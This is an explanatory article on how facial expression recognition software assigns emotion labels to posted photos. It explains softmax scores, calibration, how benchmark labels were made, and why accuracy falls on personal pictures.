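# Inferring emotions from people's posted photographs: how accurate it is and what it does to privacy

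## How does software turn a photograph into an emotion label?

Facial expression recognition is the automatic analysis of a face in a photograph or video to work out what the face expresses. Amazon and Google offer it as an online service, and free research packages do much the same job. *OpenFace 3.0* (2025), for example, accepts single pictures and requires no background in machine learning. Almost anyone can therefore run such software on pictures people post of themselves and their friends, and attach an emotion to someone who never mentioned one. The accuracy of those labels and their effect on privacy both depend on what the software computes.

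Suppose a woman posts a photo from a beach holiday in which she faces the camera and smiles. Somebody runs it through an expression model, a program that takes a face image and returns emotion labels or scores, and gets "happiness 0.93". This score does not mean that she was very happy or that there is a 93 per cent chance that she was happy, though most people would read it in one of those ways.

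The displayed expression, the perceived emotion and the felt emotion are different things. The displayed expression is the visible arrangement of her face, with raised cheeks, lip corners pulled up and teeth showing. The perceived emotion is the one observers say her face shows, and nearly everyone would say happiness. The felt emotion is what she experienced when the photograph was taken, which researchers usually find out by asking. She may have been delighted, or she may have just quarrelled about the hotel and smiled because a friend was holding up a phone, and the pixels could be the same in both cases.

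*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, uses "facial expression recognition" only for what the face displays. It puts felt emotion, pain and depression under a broader heading, facial affect recognition, because nobody can observe those states directly and researchers typically bring in other evidence, such as voice or context. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the same distinction for customers of its image-analysis service, Rekognition. Its reference page for the emotion output, *Emotion*, states that a prediction is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", and gives the example of a person who puts on a sad face without being sad.

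### From the picture to a list of features

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The program first finds the faces in that grid. Older detectors looked for hand-designed patterns of light and dark. Current ones are neural networks that return a rectangle around each face and often a few anchor points, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth.

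The detector produces its own confidence score, which is easy to mistake for an emotion score. AWS's *FaceDetail* defines it as confidence that the rectangle contains a face and not some other object, such as a tree. At this stage the program has not computed anything about emotion. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Detecting faces* gives a detection confidence of 0.93, the same number as in the holiday example, and separately rates joy as "VERY_LIKELY". A reader could wrongly record the 0.93 as a joy score, but it is only the program's confidence that the picture contains a face.

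Next, the program aligns the face to correct for head tilt and distance from the camera, which have little to do with expression. It locates landmarks on the face and uses them to rotate, scale and shift it into a standard position. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that uses either 68 points on the flat image or a three-dimensional mesh of 468 points. The program then crops the face and resizes it to a fixed format, for instance 224 by 224 pixels. It usually discards everything else, such as the beach, a friend's arm and the caption. The cropped image keeps the displayed expression, along with other information such as age, make-up and lighting.

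The cropped image then goes through a neural network that extracts features. Until about 2013, engineers mostly wrote the features by hand, as formulas for edges and skin texture, and a simple classifier used them to assign the emotion label. A convolutional network learns the features instead. Each layer slides small grids of weights across its input, multiplies and sums the values, and passes the result to the next layer. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger arrangements, such as a crease beside the mouth. Newer designs called transformers cut the face into patches and compute how each patch relates to all the others. Both designs produce a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarise the face. Nobody has assigned a meaning to any of these numbers, and Wu and colleagues call the learned cues "human uninterpretable".

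The weights come from training on examples, and the choice of examples determines what the network can learn. *AffectNet* (2017), a widely used collection, contains more than a million facial images found by entering 1,250 emotion-related keywords in six languages into three search engines. People labeled about half of the images by hand. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the network's score for the annotators' label and lower its scores for the other labels.

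The annotators saw only the photograph, so they recorded the emotion they perceived in it, not what the person felt. Their labels are the ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. A network trained on these labels uses the displayed expression to estimate perceived emotion. Making the network bigger or the photo sharper does not make it estimate felt emotion instead.

### From features to 0.93

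The last layer of the network turns the features into one raw score per label. Raw scores can be negative or large and have no natural unit, so the program passes them through a function called the softmax. With K labels and raw scores z₁ to z_K, the output for label k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where e is about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the outputs add up to one. Here is the holiday photo in a model with only three labels:

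| Label | Raw score z | e to the power z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 49.40 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.05 |
| Sadness | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 53.12 | 1.00 |

The program reports the label with the largest output, and there is the "happiness 0.93".

This number cannot be the strength of a feeling, or even of a smile. Subtracting 2 from all three raw scores lowers the one for happiness to 1.9 but leaves the outputs unchanged, because the softmax responds only to differences between labels. Adding a fourth label, surprise, with a raw score of 3.0 to the original three raises the total to 73.21 and lowers the output for happiness to 0.67, even though her face and the evidence for happiness are the same. A faint smile that resembles nothing else on the list can therefore score higher than a big laugh that looks a bit like crying. Researchers who want the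 strength of an expression treat it as a separate task, with its own labels and models.

Outputs that add up to one also can't indicate "none of these" unless the developers add a category for it. Without one, someone squinting into the sun still gets scores for anger, disgust and so on that add up to one. AWS includes the value UNKNOWN in its list for Rekognition.

A score of 0.93 can be read as a probability only if the network is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that if a calibrated network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The softmax doesn't guarantee this. It only guarantees positive numbers that sum to one. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of a 1990s design with a modern one of 110 layers on a standard set of object photos. The old network's average confidence closely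 matched its accuracy, while the modern network was more accurate but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They trace part of the problem to training. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its training error by pushing its outputs closer to one, which raises its confidence without improving its accuracy.

Those pictures were not of faces, but expression models have the same fault. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, measured it in four public models using expected calibration error. This statistic groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If a bin holds 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.93, and 160 are right, the accuracy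 is 0.80 and the gap is 0.13. The four models' errors ranged from 0.094 to 0.158.

Ten people voted on each clip. When they agreed, the models were well calibrated, but the more the votes split, the more overconfident the models became. Ordinary training treats a clip with ten votes for one emotion the same as a clip with six votes for it and two each for two others, because both have the same majority label. Wang and colleagues used short video clips, so the exact figures may not carry over to still photos. There is no obvious reason for stills to be easier, though, since they give both annotators and software less information.

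Guo and colleagues found that overconfidence can be corrected surprisingly well by dividing all the raw scores by one constant, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the holiday photo's outputs become 0.73, 0.17 and 0.10, so the label stays the same but the confidence falls. Developers choose the constant by checking predictions against labelled images held back from training. The method's weakness is that it assumes later images resemble those. When they don't, the raw outputs become even more overconfident, according to *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), a paper on image classifiers in general. A temperature that suits a research collection may therefore not suit somebody's holiday album.

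If all of that went well and the 0.93 were perfectly calibrated, annotators would label about 93 of every 100 faces with this score as happy. The score would then be a real probability about the perceived emotion. Inferring what the woman felt also requires knowing how often people who look happy in such pictures are happy, which calibration cannot provide.

### Labels, muscles and scales

The usual list of labels goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. In a review, Ekman (1993) reported that people in Western and Eastern literate cultures largely agreed when matching emotion words to facial expressions. He and Wallace Friesen had extended the finding to a preliterate culture in New Guinea whose members could not have learned the expressions from the media. Ekman concluded that a small set of expressions is universal and called the corresponding emotions basic: happiness, sadness, anger,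 fear, surprise, disgust and sometimes a seventh, such as contempt.

Other psychologists dispute both the universality and the number. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* cites work arguing for more than six recognisable expressions and work arguing for fewer. It adds that people do not fully agree on the labels even within one society, with adults matching the intended label about 80 per cent of the time on a standard set of expression photographs. Ekman also accepted that people's expressions may not match their feelings. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* explains that he coined the term "display rules" for what people learn growing up about when, how and to whom they may show emotion. Smiling for a holiday photo seems to follow such a rule.

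Emotion-recognition software uses Ekman's list of six emotions, with changes that vary by product. OpenAHBU uses eight labels for still images: Ekman's six, contempt and neutral. Rekognition leaves out contempt and includes calm and confused. The softmax divides a fixed total among the available labels, so a score of 0.93 from one product does not measure the same thing as 0.93 from another.

Some programs return action units instead of emotion words. Action units are coded movements of single facial muscles or muscle groups, from a system Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. In the holiday photo, a program might report unit 6 (raised cheeks) and unit 12 (lip corners pulled up). OpenAHBU detects whether each of 18 units is present and estimates the strength of 14. Strength is usually scored from 0 to 5. Action units describe only the displayed expression, so they require the least inference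 of any output. They are also the easiest to check, because a trained coder can look at the same picture and see whether the cheeks are raised.

The remaining common output is a pair of numbers, one for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and one for arousal (calm to excited), each typically from -1 to 1. These scales come from the circumplex model in psychology. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that the model treats particular moods and emotions as combinations of valence and arousal. The woman on the beach might score 0.8 for valence and 0.3 for arousal. The scales suit mild or mixed expressions that no single word fits.

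Researchers disagree about what valence and arousal describe. Wu and colleagues class them as psychological states of the person, one level deeper than expressions and action units. Georgiou and colleagues treat them as properties that observers perceive in the face. The second reading fits the data better, because Wu and colleagues train their valence and arousal models partly on AffectNet, where annotators assigned the numbers by looking at web images, just as they assigned the emotion words. Using scales instead of words therefore makes the output more detailed, but doesn't bring it closer to what the person felt.

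One program can return all of these at once. OpenFace 3.0 runs a single shared network and feeds its features to separate output layers for action units, eight expression labels and gaze direction. OpenAHBU can use its valence and arousal estimates to adjust its expression labels, and vice versa. Agreement between two outputs of the same package is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

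### Two tasks with the same vocabulary

A program can also predict how a picture makes its viewers feel. The output looks the same, such as "sadness 0.8", but it refers to the viewer's emotion rather than that of anyone in the picture. For example, a photo of a grinning friend who has since died may evoke grief, and a photo of an empty beach may evoke plenty of emotion despite having no face in it.

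Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested 16 vision-language models (general models that take images and text and answer in text) on this task. They used three picture collections from psychology, for which dozens of people per image had rated their own reactions. One collection contains animals, objects and landscapes as well as people. The models had to name the emotion with the highest average human rating, and the best reached 69 per cent on one collection and 84 per cent on another, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. In a further test, some of the models estimated how strongly an average person would react. Their estimates matched the human ratings well for valence but much less well for arousal. None of these tests measured how well the models read faces. Research on reading faces is also called "emotion recognition from images",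 so an accuracy figure from one kind of research can easily be cited as evidence about the other.

The other neighbouring task is guessing the mood of the person who posted the picture. Software might use the colours, the filter, the caption, the hour of posting or friends' comments, and the poster need not appear in the photo. Unlike expression recognition, this task aims at felt emotion or lasting mood, and a fair test of it needs information from the poster, such as answers to a questionnaire. A company can combine the two tasks, and the resulting emotional profile may not show which part came from a face and which from a caption.

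### What is different about a posted photo

Laboratory collections contain evenly lit faces turned straight to the camera. Expressions in the classic collections are posed, as they often are in posted photos, but different people ask for the poses, and for different reasons. In a laboratory, a researcher asks for fear and labels the picture as fear. When a friend taking a photo at the beach says "smile", people smile regardless of how they feel.

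The woman then chooses which expression the public will see, before a stranger's software analyzes the photo. She may have eleven shots in which she is blinking or looks annoyed, and post the twelfth. She may also brighten it, smooth the skin or apply a filter, which changes some of the texture that the network turns into features. Collections like AffectNet, which gather images from search engines, are closer to posted photographs than laboratory portraits are, but searching for emotion keywords is still an odd way to sample what people put in their albums.

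Posted photos also often show several people. According to AWS's *detect-faces*, the company's face detector returns details for the 100 largest faces in an image, works best on frontal faces, and may miss faces that are turned away or partly hidden. A group photo therefore produces several emotion labels, may leave someone out, and gives the expression model no way to link any label to the account that posted it. That link requires something else, such as a tag or face recognition, and a mistake there attributes one person's expression to someone else.

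A woman might post a photograph to show her friends where she was, or to please the friend who took it. If nobody recorded how she felt at the time, whoever runs the software on the photograph can't check whether the emotion label is right.

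## What do the benchmark scores measure?

Developers test expression models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled pictures. The model labels each picture, and its score is the percentage of its answers that match the existing labels. In their June 2026 review, Georgiou and colleagues list top scores of 92.6 per cent on a collection called RAF-DB, 68.4 per cent on AffectNet with seven labels and 68.5 per cent on AffectNet with eight. How well these scores measure accuracy at identifying people's emotions depends on where the existing labels came from.

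### Expressions made to order

The older collections come from laboratories. *Comparing Facial Expression Recognition in Humans and Machines* (Park and Wallraven, 2021) describes CK+, a classic set of 593 video sequences of 123 people. Each sequence starts with a neutral face and builds to an intended expression, such as anger or surprise. One model has scored 99.7 per cent on CK+.

JAFFE is smaller, with 213 pictures of ten Japanese women, but we know much more about how it was made. Lyons (2021) recounts in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* how he and two colleagues created it in 1996 with volunteers from a university psychology department. Each volunteer faced the camera through a semi-reflective pane, watched her reflection and triggered the shutter herself. The researchers gave her words for six expressions and an expressionless face, but did not coach her. Sixty other women then rated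 each picture on a five-level scale for each of the six emotion words.

Every JAFFE picture has two kinds of label, the expression the researchers requested and the emotion observers perceived. Neither records what the volunteer felt while posing. Observers gave the requested emotion the highest rating for all the happy poses and 81 per cent of poses overall, but for only 25 per cent of fear poses, in which they more often saw surprise or disgust. A model that labels one of those fear poses "surprise" may match the perceived emotion but not the requested one.

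In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen used JAFFE as the main example in *Excavating AI*, an essay about the assumptions behind collections of training pictures. They argued that JAFFE rests on several unstated claims, including that there is "a fixed relationship between a person's facial expression and her true emotional ...". They also objected that a label like "angry" hides that the woman pictured is only mimicking anger.

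Lyons replied that he and his colleagues had not made that claim. They built JAFFE to test a mathematical model of how the brain's visual cortex represents faces, by checking whether pictures that are similar according to the model also look similar to people. They needed ratings of the perceived expression for this test, and it made no difference whether the volunteers felt anything. The file that comes with the pictures includes a warning that the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion".

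The documentation confirms that Lyons is right about what JAFFE's creators claimed, and he agrees with Crawford and Paglen that the pictures show performances. But JAFFE later became a popular benchmark, and anyone who presents a high score on it as success in recognising emotions is making the assumption that Crawford and Paglen criticised. Lyons himself warned a conference in 2007 that classifying expressions on benchmarks was a different research problem from recognising emotion.

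### Faces found by keyword

The larger collections come from the web. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, describe how two researchers built FER-2013. They combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity, and searched Google Images for nearly 600 of the resulting phrases. They kept the first 1,000 results for each phrase and cropped the faces. Human checkers removed pictures that didn't fit the label, and the researchers shrank the rest to greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels. Each label is the search word sorted into one of seven categories, so a face might be labelled "angry" because it turned up in a search for "enraged" and the checker didn't object.

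Search words are poor labels unless people check the pictures. *AffectNet* collected pictures by searching for phrases such as "furious young lady" and "astonished senior", and then had annotators label them from scratch. The annotators labelled 4 per cent of the pictures from searches for fear as fear and 29 per cent as happy. The researchers suspect that people mostly publish pictures in which they look cheerful. They also excluded stock-photo sites and words such as "cartoon" and "birthday" from the searches, so AffectNet probably has fewer birthday pictures than an ordinary album.

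The University of Denver team hired and trained twelve people to annotate pictures for AffectNet. For each picture, annotators could choose one of eight expressions, or "none", "uncertain" or "non-face". Because time and money were short, only one person labeled each picture, except for 36,000 that two people labeled as a check.

AffectNet has one person's label for each picture, but other teams collected more. Li, Deng and Du (2017), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, collected about 40 labels for each of RAF-DB's roughly 30,000 pictures and used statistics to filter out the unreliable ones. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, had ten online workers relabel each picture in FER-2013 to produce FER+. They had first stopped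 as soon as two workers agreed, but the labels weren't good enough. They later checked 10,000 pictures to see how often a smaller group reached the same answer as the majority of all ten. Three workers matched it 46 per cent of the time, five about 67 per cent, and seven more than 80 per cent.

Some of this disagreement comes from the faces themselves. Li and colleagues found that real-world faces often show a mixture of expressions, which a single word can't capture. Barsoum and colleagues improved their results by only a little over one percentage point when they trained a network on the full spread of the ten votes instead of the majority label. In *Multi-dimensional, nuanced and subjective*, nine annotators didn't choose a single word but rated each of 1,000 faces separately for Ekman's six expressions and for 15 combinations of them.

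EmotioNet is a collection of a million pictures whose emotion labels follow from fixed definitions based on facial action units. *EmotioNet Challenge* (Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) reports that a program marked the action units in 950,000 of the pictures, with about 81 per cent accuracy, and expert coders marked the other 50,000. "Happy" means pulled-up lip corners and parted lips, while "fearful" requires four action units, including raised inner brows and stretched lips. An EmotioNet label therefore describes the displayed expression, regardless of what an observer might call it.

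Nobody asked the people pictured in these web collections what they felt. Georgiou and colleagues include one benchmark with self-reports, Hume-Reaction, in which the people in the videos rated their own emotional reactions. The best model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.53 with those ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct labels, but it comes from one of the few tests that provide evidence about what people felt.

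### How far the labels limit the score

These are the review's highest scores for models trained and tested on the same collection of pictures. Scores are usually lower when the test pictures come from a different collection.

| Benchmark | Labels per picture | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | About 40 | 92.6% |
| FER+ | 10 | 91.6% |
| FER-2013 | Search word plus a human check | 74.1% |
| AffectNet, eight labels | 1 | 68.5% |
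| AffectNet, seven labels | 1 | 68.4% |

Georgiou and colleagues took these figures from the original papers, which used different training data and procedures, so small differences between scores mean little. The 68.5 per cent for eight-label AffectNet, for example, looks a bit odd because it dates from 2020 and the next-best result, from 2026, is 65.1 per cent.

FER-2013 and FER+ make the most telling comparison because they contain the same pictures with different labels. Newer models may explain some of the gap of more than 17 points between their record scores, but the labels probably explain some of it too. Barsoum and colleagues' 2016 network is older than both record holders, yet it matched between 82 and 94 per cent of the FER+ labels for neutral, happy, surprised and angry faces.

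 A model can't learn to predict an annotator's slips, so fewer slips in the labels mean a higher score for the same skill.

Georgiou and colleagues similarly argue that the annotation limits how high models can score, and that the models' own weaknesses only partly explain the results. When two AffectNet annotators labelled the same picture, they chose the same category only 60.7 per cent of the time, and the best models' scores are close to that figure. On RAF-DB, the five highest scores lie within about half a percentage point of each other.

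A model can score 68 per cent when two people agree on 61 per cent because it can learn which label annotators most often give to each kind of face and apply it consistently. Suppose that nine of the twelve annotators call a certain kind of wide-eyed face surprise, and the other three call it fear. Two annotators picked at random will agree on such a face 59 per cent of the time. A model that always answers "surprise" will match a randomly chosen annotator 75 per cent of the time.

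A model can learn one annotator's habits in the same way. If one person labelled most of the pictures from a particular set of searches, and tended to see contempt where others saw a neutral face, the model could learn to answer "contempt" for such pictures. The same person would have labelled similar test pictures, so the model would score higher on them than a second annotator who saw neutral faces.

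A model that beats people on such a benchmark is better at predicting the stored labels, which is a narrower skill than reading faces. Researchers have missed this distinction before. After an early neural network did well on JAFFE, one of Lyons's collaborators concluded that it had exceeded human performance. Lyons objected that the network had trained on the requested expressions, whereas the human observers had never been told them. On FER-2013, the winning model in the original contest scored 71.2 per cent, against about 65 per cent for people in a small test by Goodfellow. New annotators did even worse in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016), matching 58.2 per cent of the labels.

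The 60.7 per cent is also a slightly unfair comparison, because it includes pictures that an annotator marked as "none", "uncertain" or "non-face", which the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark also has 500 pictures for each expression, while the 36,000 double-labelled pictures contain far more happy faces than anything else. The AffectNet paper gives agreement figures for each category, which allow a rough correction. If we count only cases in which both annotators chose one of the eight expressions, and weight each expression equally, agreement rises to about 72 per cent. That is above the best model's score, so it isn't clear that any model outperforms a second annotator.

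### Why a high score can hide failures on rare expressions

Happy faces are common in these collections, and some other expressions are very rare. FER-2013 has 8,989 pictures labelled happiness and 547 labelled disgust. A model can do badly on the rare labels with hardly any effect on its overall score.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 pictures. Each row shows how a model labelled the pictures with a given stored label.

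| Stored label | Model: happy | Model: neutral | Model: fear | Model: disgust | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 570 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 600 | 95% |
| Neutral | 25 | 270 | 3 | 2 | 300 | 90% |
| Fear | 15 | 27 | 15 | 3 | 60 | 25% |
| Disgust | 8 | 22 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 20% |

Recall is the share of pictures with a given stored label that the model gets right. If N is the number of pictures, K the number of labels, n_k the number of pictures with stored label k, and c_k the number of those that the model labels correctly, then

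$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_K}{N}$$

$$\text{average recall} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_K}{n_K}\right)$$

The model's accuracy is (570 + 270 + 15 + 8) / 1,000, or 86.3 per cent. Its average recall is (95 + 90 + 25 + 20) / 4, or 57.5 per cent. Accuracy weights every picture equally, so the 900 happy and neutral faces largely determine it, while average recall weights every label equally. A program that answers "happy" every time would get 60 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent average recall.

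In 2017, the AffectNet team tested a commercial emotion service from Microsoft. It correctly identified 94 per cent of the neutral faces and 85 per cent of the happy ones, but only 25 per cent of the fearful and 4 per cent of the contemptuous ones. Its accuracy was 68 per cent on the original test pictures and 48 per cent once the team had balanced the mix of expressions. The team's own basic network fell from 72 to 54 per cent. When the team retrained it with heavier penalties for mistakes on rare expressions, its score on the original pictures dropped to 64 per cent, but its score on the balanced set rose to 63 per cent because it was much better at recognising those expressions.

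The AffectNet benchmark in use today has equal numbers of each expression, so accuracy and average recall are equal. This is another reason its scores look low beside RAF-DB's 92.6 per cent, which is plain accuracy. Georgiou and colleagues note that neutral and happy faces predominate in most public collections.

Accuracy can mislead even more when a benchmark treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The EmotioNet contest did this for 16 emotion categories, and the winner's accuracy was 94.1 per cent. If each picture belongs to one category, a program that answers "no" to every question is right 15 times out of 16, or 93.75 per cent of the time. The winner's F1 score was only 0.255 out of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, so it does not count correct "no" answers.

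Precision matters most to someone whose photo has received a label, and it depends on the mix of pictures. In the invented test, the model labelled 23 photos "fear" and was right about 15 of them, a precision of 65 per cent. If 1,000 holiday photos included four fearful faces and the rest were happy or neutral, the same model, at the same error rates, would find one of the four and wrongly label six or seven others as fear. Only about one in eight of its "fear" labels would be correct.

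## Why does accuracy fall on personal photographs?

A benchmark's test pictures usually come from the same collection as its training pictures, so the same people found, cropped and labelled both. Personal photographs have no such link to the training pictures. Researchers use cross-dataset tests to measure how well a model works on unfamiliar pictures, training it on one collection and testing it on another.

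Georgiou and colleagues reviewed published results for models trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. S2D, a recent transformer model, scores 92.21 per cent on RAF-DB when trained on that collection, but only 76.16 per cent when trained on AffectNet. Its score on AffectNet falls from 66.42 to 47.57 per cent when it is trained on RAF-DB instead. A ResNet-50, an older type of convolutional network, averages 58.79 per cent on five other collections after training on RAF-DB. Few developers publish such tests, so the size of the drop is unknown for most models.

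Other teams have found similar drops. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three well-known models on three web collections and tested each version on all three. On every collection, each model did best when it had trained on that collection. The largest drop was for DMUE, which scored 65 per cent on the ExpW collection after training on it and 39 per cent after training on AffectNet. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, ran similar tests with a large transformer. Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) ran the largest study, *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, which tested a ResNet-50 on all 132 pairings of twelve collections.

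All four sources include transfers between AffectNet and RAF-DB:

| Model and source | RAF-DB, trained there | RAF-DB, trained on AffectNet | AffectNet, trained there | AffectNet, trained on RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2D, Georgiou and colleagues | 92.2% | 76.2% | 66.4% | 47.6% |
| POSTER++, Jamróz and colleagues | 92% | 75% | 67% | 49% |
| Large transformer, Turnbull and colleagues | 92.9% | 72.2% | 66.2% | 49.5% |
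| ResNet-50, Suresh and colleagues | 85.3% | 79.8% | 55.8% | 45.3% |

The RAF-DB results are the better guide to posted photos because its pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, though its creators found them by searching for emotion words. After training on AffectNet, the four models got between 72 and 80 per cent of the RAF-DB pictures right. This is probably the best available estimate of how often software agrees with observers about a face in a posted photo, as long as the software finds the face and the mix of expressions is similar to RAF-DB's.

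On RAF-DB, the three newer models beat the old ResNet-50 by about seven points when they were trained on RAF-DB, but did worse than it when they were trained on AffectNet. The ResNet-50 may not be the better model, because the teams used different procedures and Turnbull and colleagues trained on only about 37,000 AffectNet pictures, compared with more than 227,000 for the ResNet-50. Still, much of the recent progress on RAF-DB seems to be in predicting that dataset's own labels.

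Across all 132 pairings, the ResNet-50 averaged 42.0 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent when it was trained and tested on the same collection. The lower average somewhat understates how well the model can do on new collections, because it includes versions trained on tiny laboratory collections, such as JAFFE with its 170 training pictures. The version trained on AffectNet averaged 64 per cent on the other eleven collections. Training on eleven collections and testing on the twelfth gave 65.6 per cent.

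### Pictures that look different

One reason for the drop is covariate shift, in which the kinds of pictures change but the correct label for any given picture does not. If x is a picture and y its label, the distribution P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a network trained on daylight portraits may not recognise a smile by candlelight, even though the correct label is the same.

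Li and Deng (2019), in *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias*, showed how much collections of face pictures differ even after the faces are cropped and aligned. They took faces from seven collections and trained a simple classifier to name the collection each face came from. With 500 training pictures per collection, it named the correct one up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Laboratory collections were the easiest to identify, while the classifier often confused web collections with each other. Li and Deng point to differences in cameras, lighting, covered faces and filters, and between professional portraits and amateur snapshots or selfies, but the experiment doesn't show which differences make expression models fail.

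Collections of web pictures also contain many professional portraits. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged 46.5 per cent of a sample from AffectNet and 35.3 per cent of one from RAF-DB to be posed. They looked for signs such as recognisable film actors, plain studio backgrounds and a direct gaze under artificial light. They sampled each emotion equally, so the shares for the full collections may differ. People also pose for holiday photos, but a picture taken on a friend's phone looks different from a studio portrait.

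*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) found a large effect on commercial software. The study ran Microsoft's Azure Face, Megvii's Face++ and Noldus's FaceReader on 1,246 laboratory photos of people posing standard expressions and 1,387 stills from films such as *Harry Potter*. Its accuracy figures leave out pictures in which the software found no usable face. The last column below counts those pictures as failures.

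| Software | Accuracy, laboratory photos | Accuracy, film stills | Film stills without a usable face | Correct share of all film stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 81% | 57% | 20% | 45% |
| Face++ | 79% | 32% | 0.5% | 32% |
| FaceReader | 97% | 31% | 74% | 8% |

FaceReader did best in the laboratory and worst on the film stills. Part of its 74 per cent is due to the researchers' choices: they followed the recommendation to discard low-quality detections and set the threshold at 70 per cent. Film stills differ from personal photos because they show actors performing under professional lighting, and the collection's creators looked for emotional scenes. But the stills share several problems with personal photos.

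**Pose.** People in snapshots look at each other, the food or the view. When a head turns, one side of the mouth may be hidden, and alignment can't recover it. The detector may also miss the face entirely, and it misses some expressions more often than others. Azure found no face in 11 per cent of the happy stills and 27 per cent of the fearful ones. Dropping the failures therefore leaves a set with a larger share of happy pictures.

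Hair, hands, masks and glasses hide parts of the face. Sunglasses cover the eyelids and often the eyebrows, so the program has to rely mostly on the mouth. It can usually still recognize a broad smile, but it may confuse fear with surprise, because both can come with an open mouth and the brows help to tell them apart.

**Low resolution.** If a face takes up a quarter of the width of a 200-pixel profile picture, it is 50 pixels wide. Enlarging it to 224 pixels for the network adds no detail. Faces in the FER-2013 dataset are about as small, at 48 pixels wide. Suresh and colleagues report that Face++ found no face in 67.9 per cent of the dataset's test pictures, and they could not explain why. Small face size is a plausible cause, but Amazon's Rekognition failed to find a face in only 0.8 per cent of the same pictures, so small faces are not a problem for every detector.

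**Filters and editing.** A smoothing filter can remove the creases around the eyes and mouth, and a colour filter changes the contrast between lips and skin. Georgiou and colleagues warn that even common changes such as blur and compression can significantly reduce accuracy. None of the cross-dataset tests above separates the effect of beauty filters from other factors, so how much these filters reduce accuracy is unknown.

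The more people there are in a picture, the smaller each face is and the harder it is to tell which one belongs to the account holder. Even profile pictures have this problem. In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, Jung, An and colleagues (2017) ran Face++ on about 10,000 Twitter profile pictures to guess gender, race and age. It found faces in about 30 per cent of them, and human checkers thought that about 80 per cent of those probably showed the account holder. So the software found a face that was probably the account holder's in only about 24 per cent of the profile pictures. It missed faces in some of the others. A newer detector would find more of those, but some profile pictures, such as those of dogs, contain no human face.

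**Subtle expressions.** People exaggerate their expressions when posing for a laboratory collection, but mostly don't in personal photographs. All three programs tended to call the film stills neutral. Azure correctly labelled 94 per cent of the neutral stills, but only 38 per cent of the stills it called neutral were actually neutral. Poor photography doesn't explain all of this, because untrained people are also harder to classify in a laboratory. In *What's in a face*, Höfling, Alpers and colleagues (2022) asked 70 untrained people to express six emotions there, and FaceReader made more mistakes on them than on pictures of trained actors. Talking may also cause errors. Küntzler and colleagues suspect it is why some actors got the label "surprise".

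Some of these faces are hard for anyone to read. The 101 people who rated the pictures for Küntzler and colleagues also chose "neutral" more often for the film stills than for the laboratory photos. Overall, Azure did about as well as the raters, though people were clearly better at recognising anger and fear.

### Different labelling rules and a different mix

The people who label one collection may call a face sad where those who label another call it neutral. Covariate shift doesn't account for this because it assumes that everyone agrees on the correct label. Li and Deng found evidence of such inconsistencies between collections, and Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion varies from one collection to the next. A model can then be marked wrong for following the labeling rules it learned. Posted photos have no official labeling rules, so if the woman's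 sister says she looks annoyed and a stranger says she looks neutral, the software's accuracy depends on whose label is used.

The mix of emotions also changes. Label shift means that some labels become more or less common (P(y) changes), while the faces within each label look the same as before (P(x | y) stays the same). In the training pictures that Suresh and colleagues used, happy faces make up 67 per cent of EmotioNet, 47 per cent of AffectNet, 39 per cent of RAF-DB and 21 per cent of the film stills.

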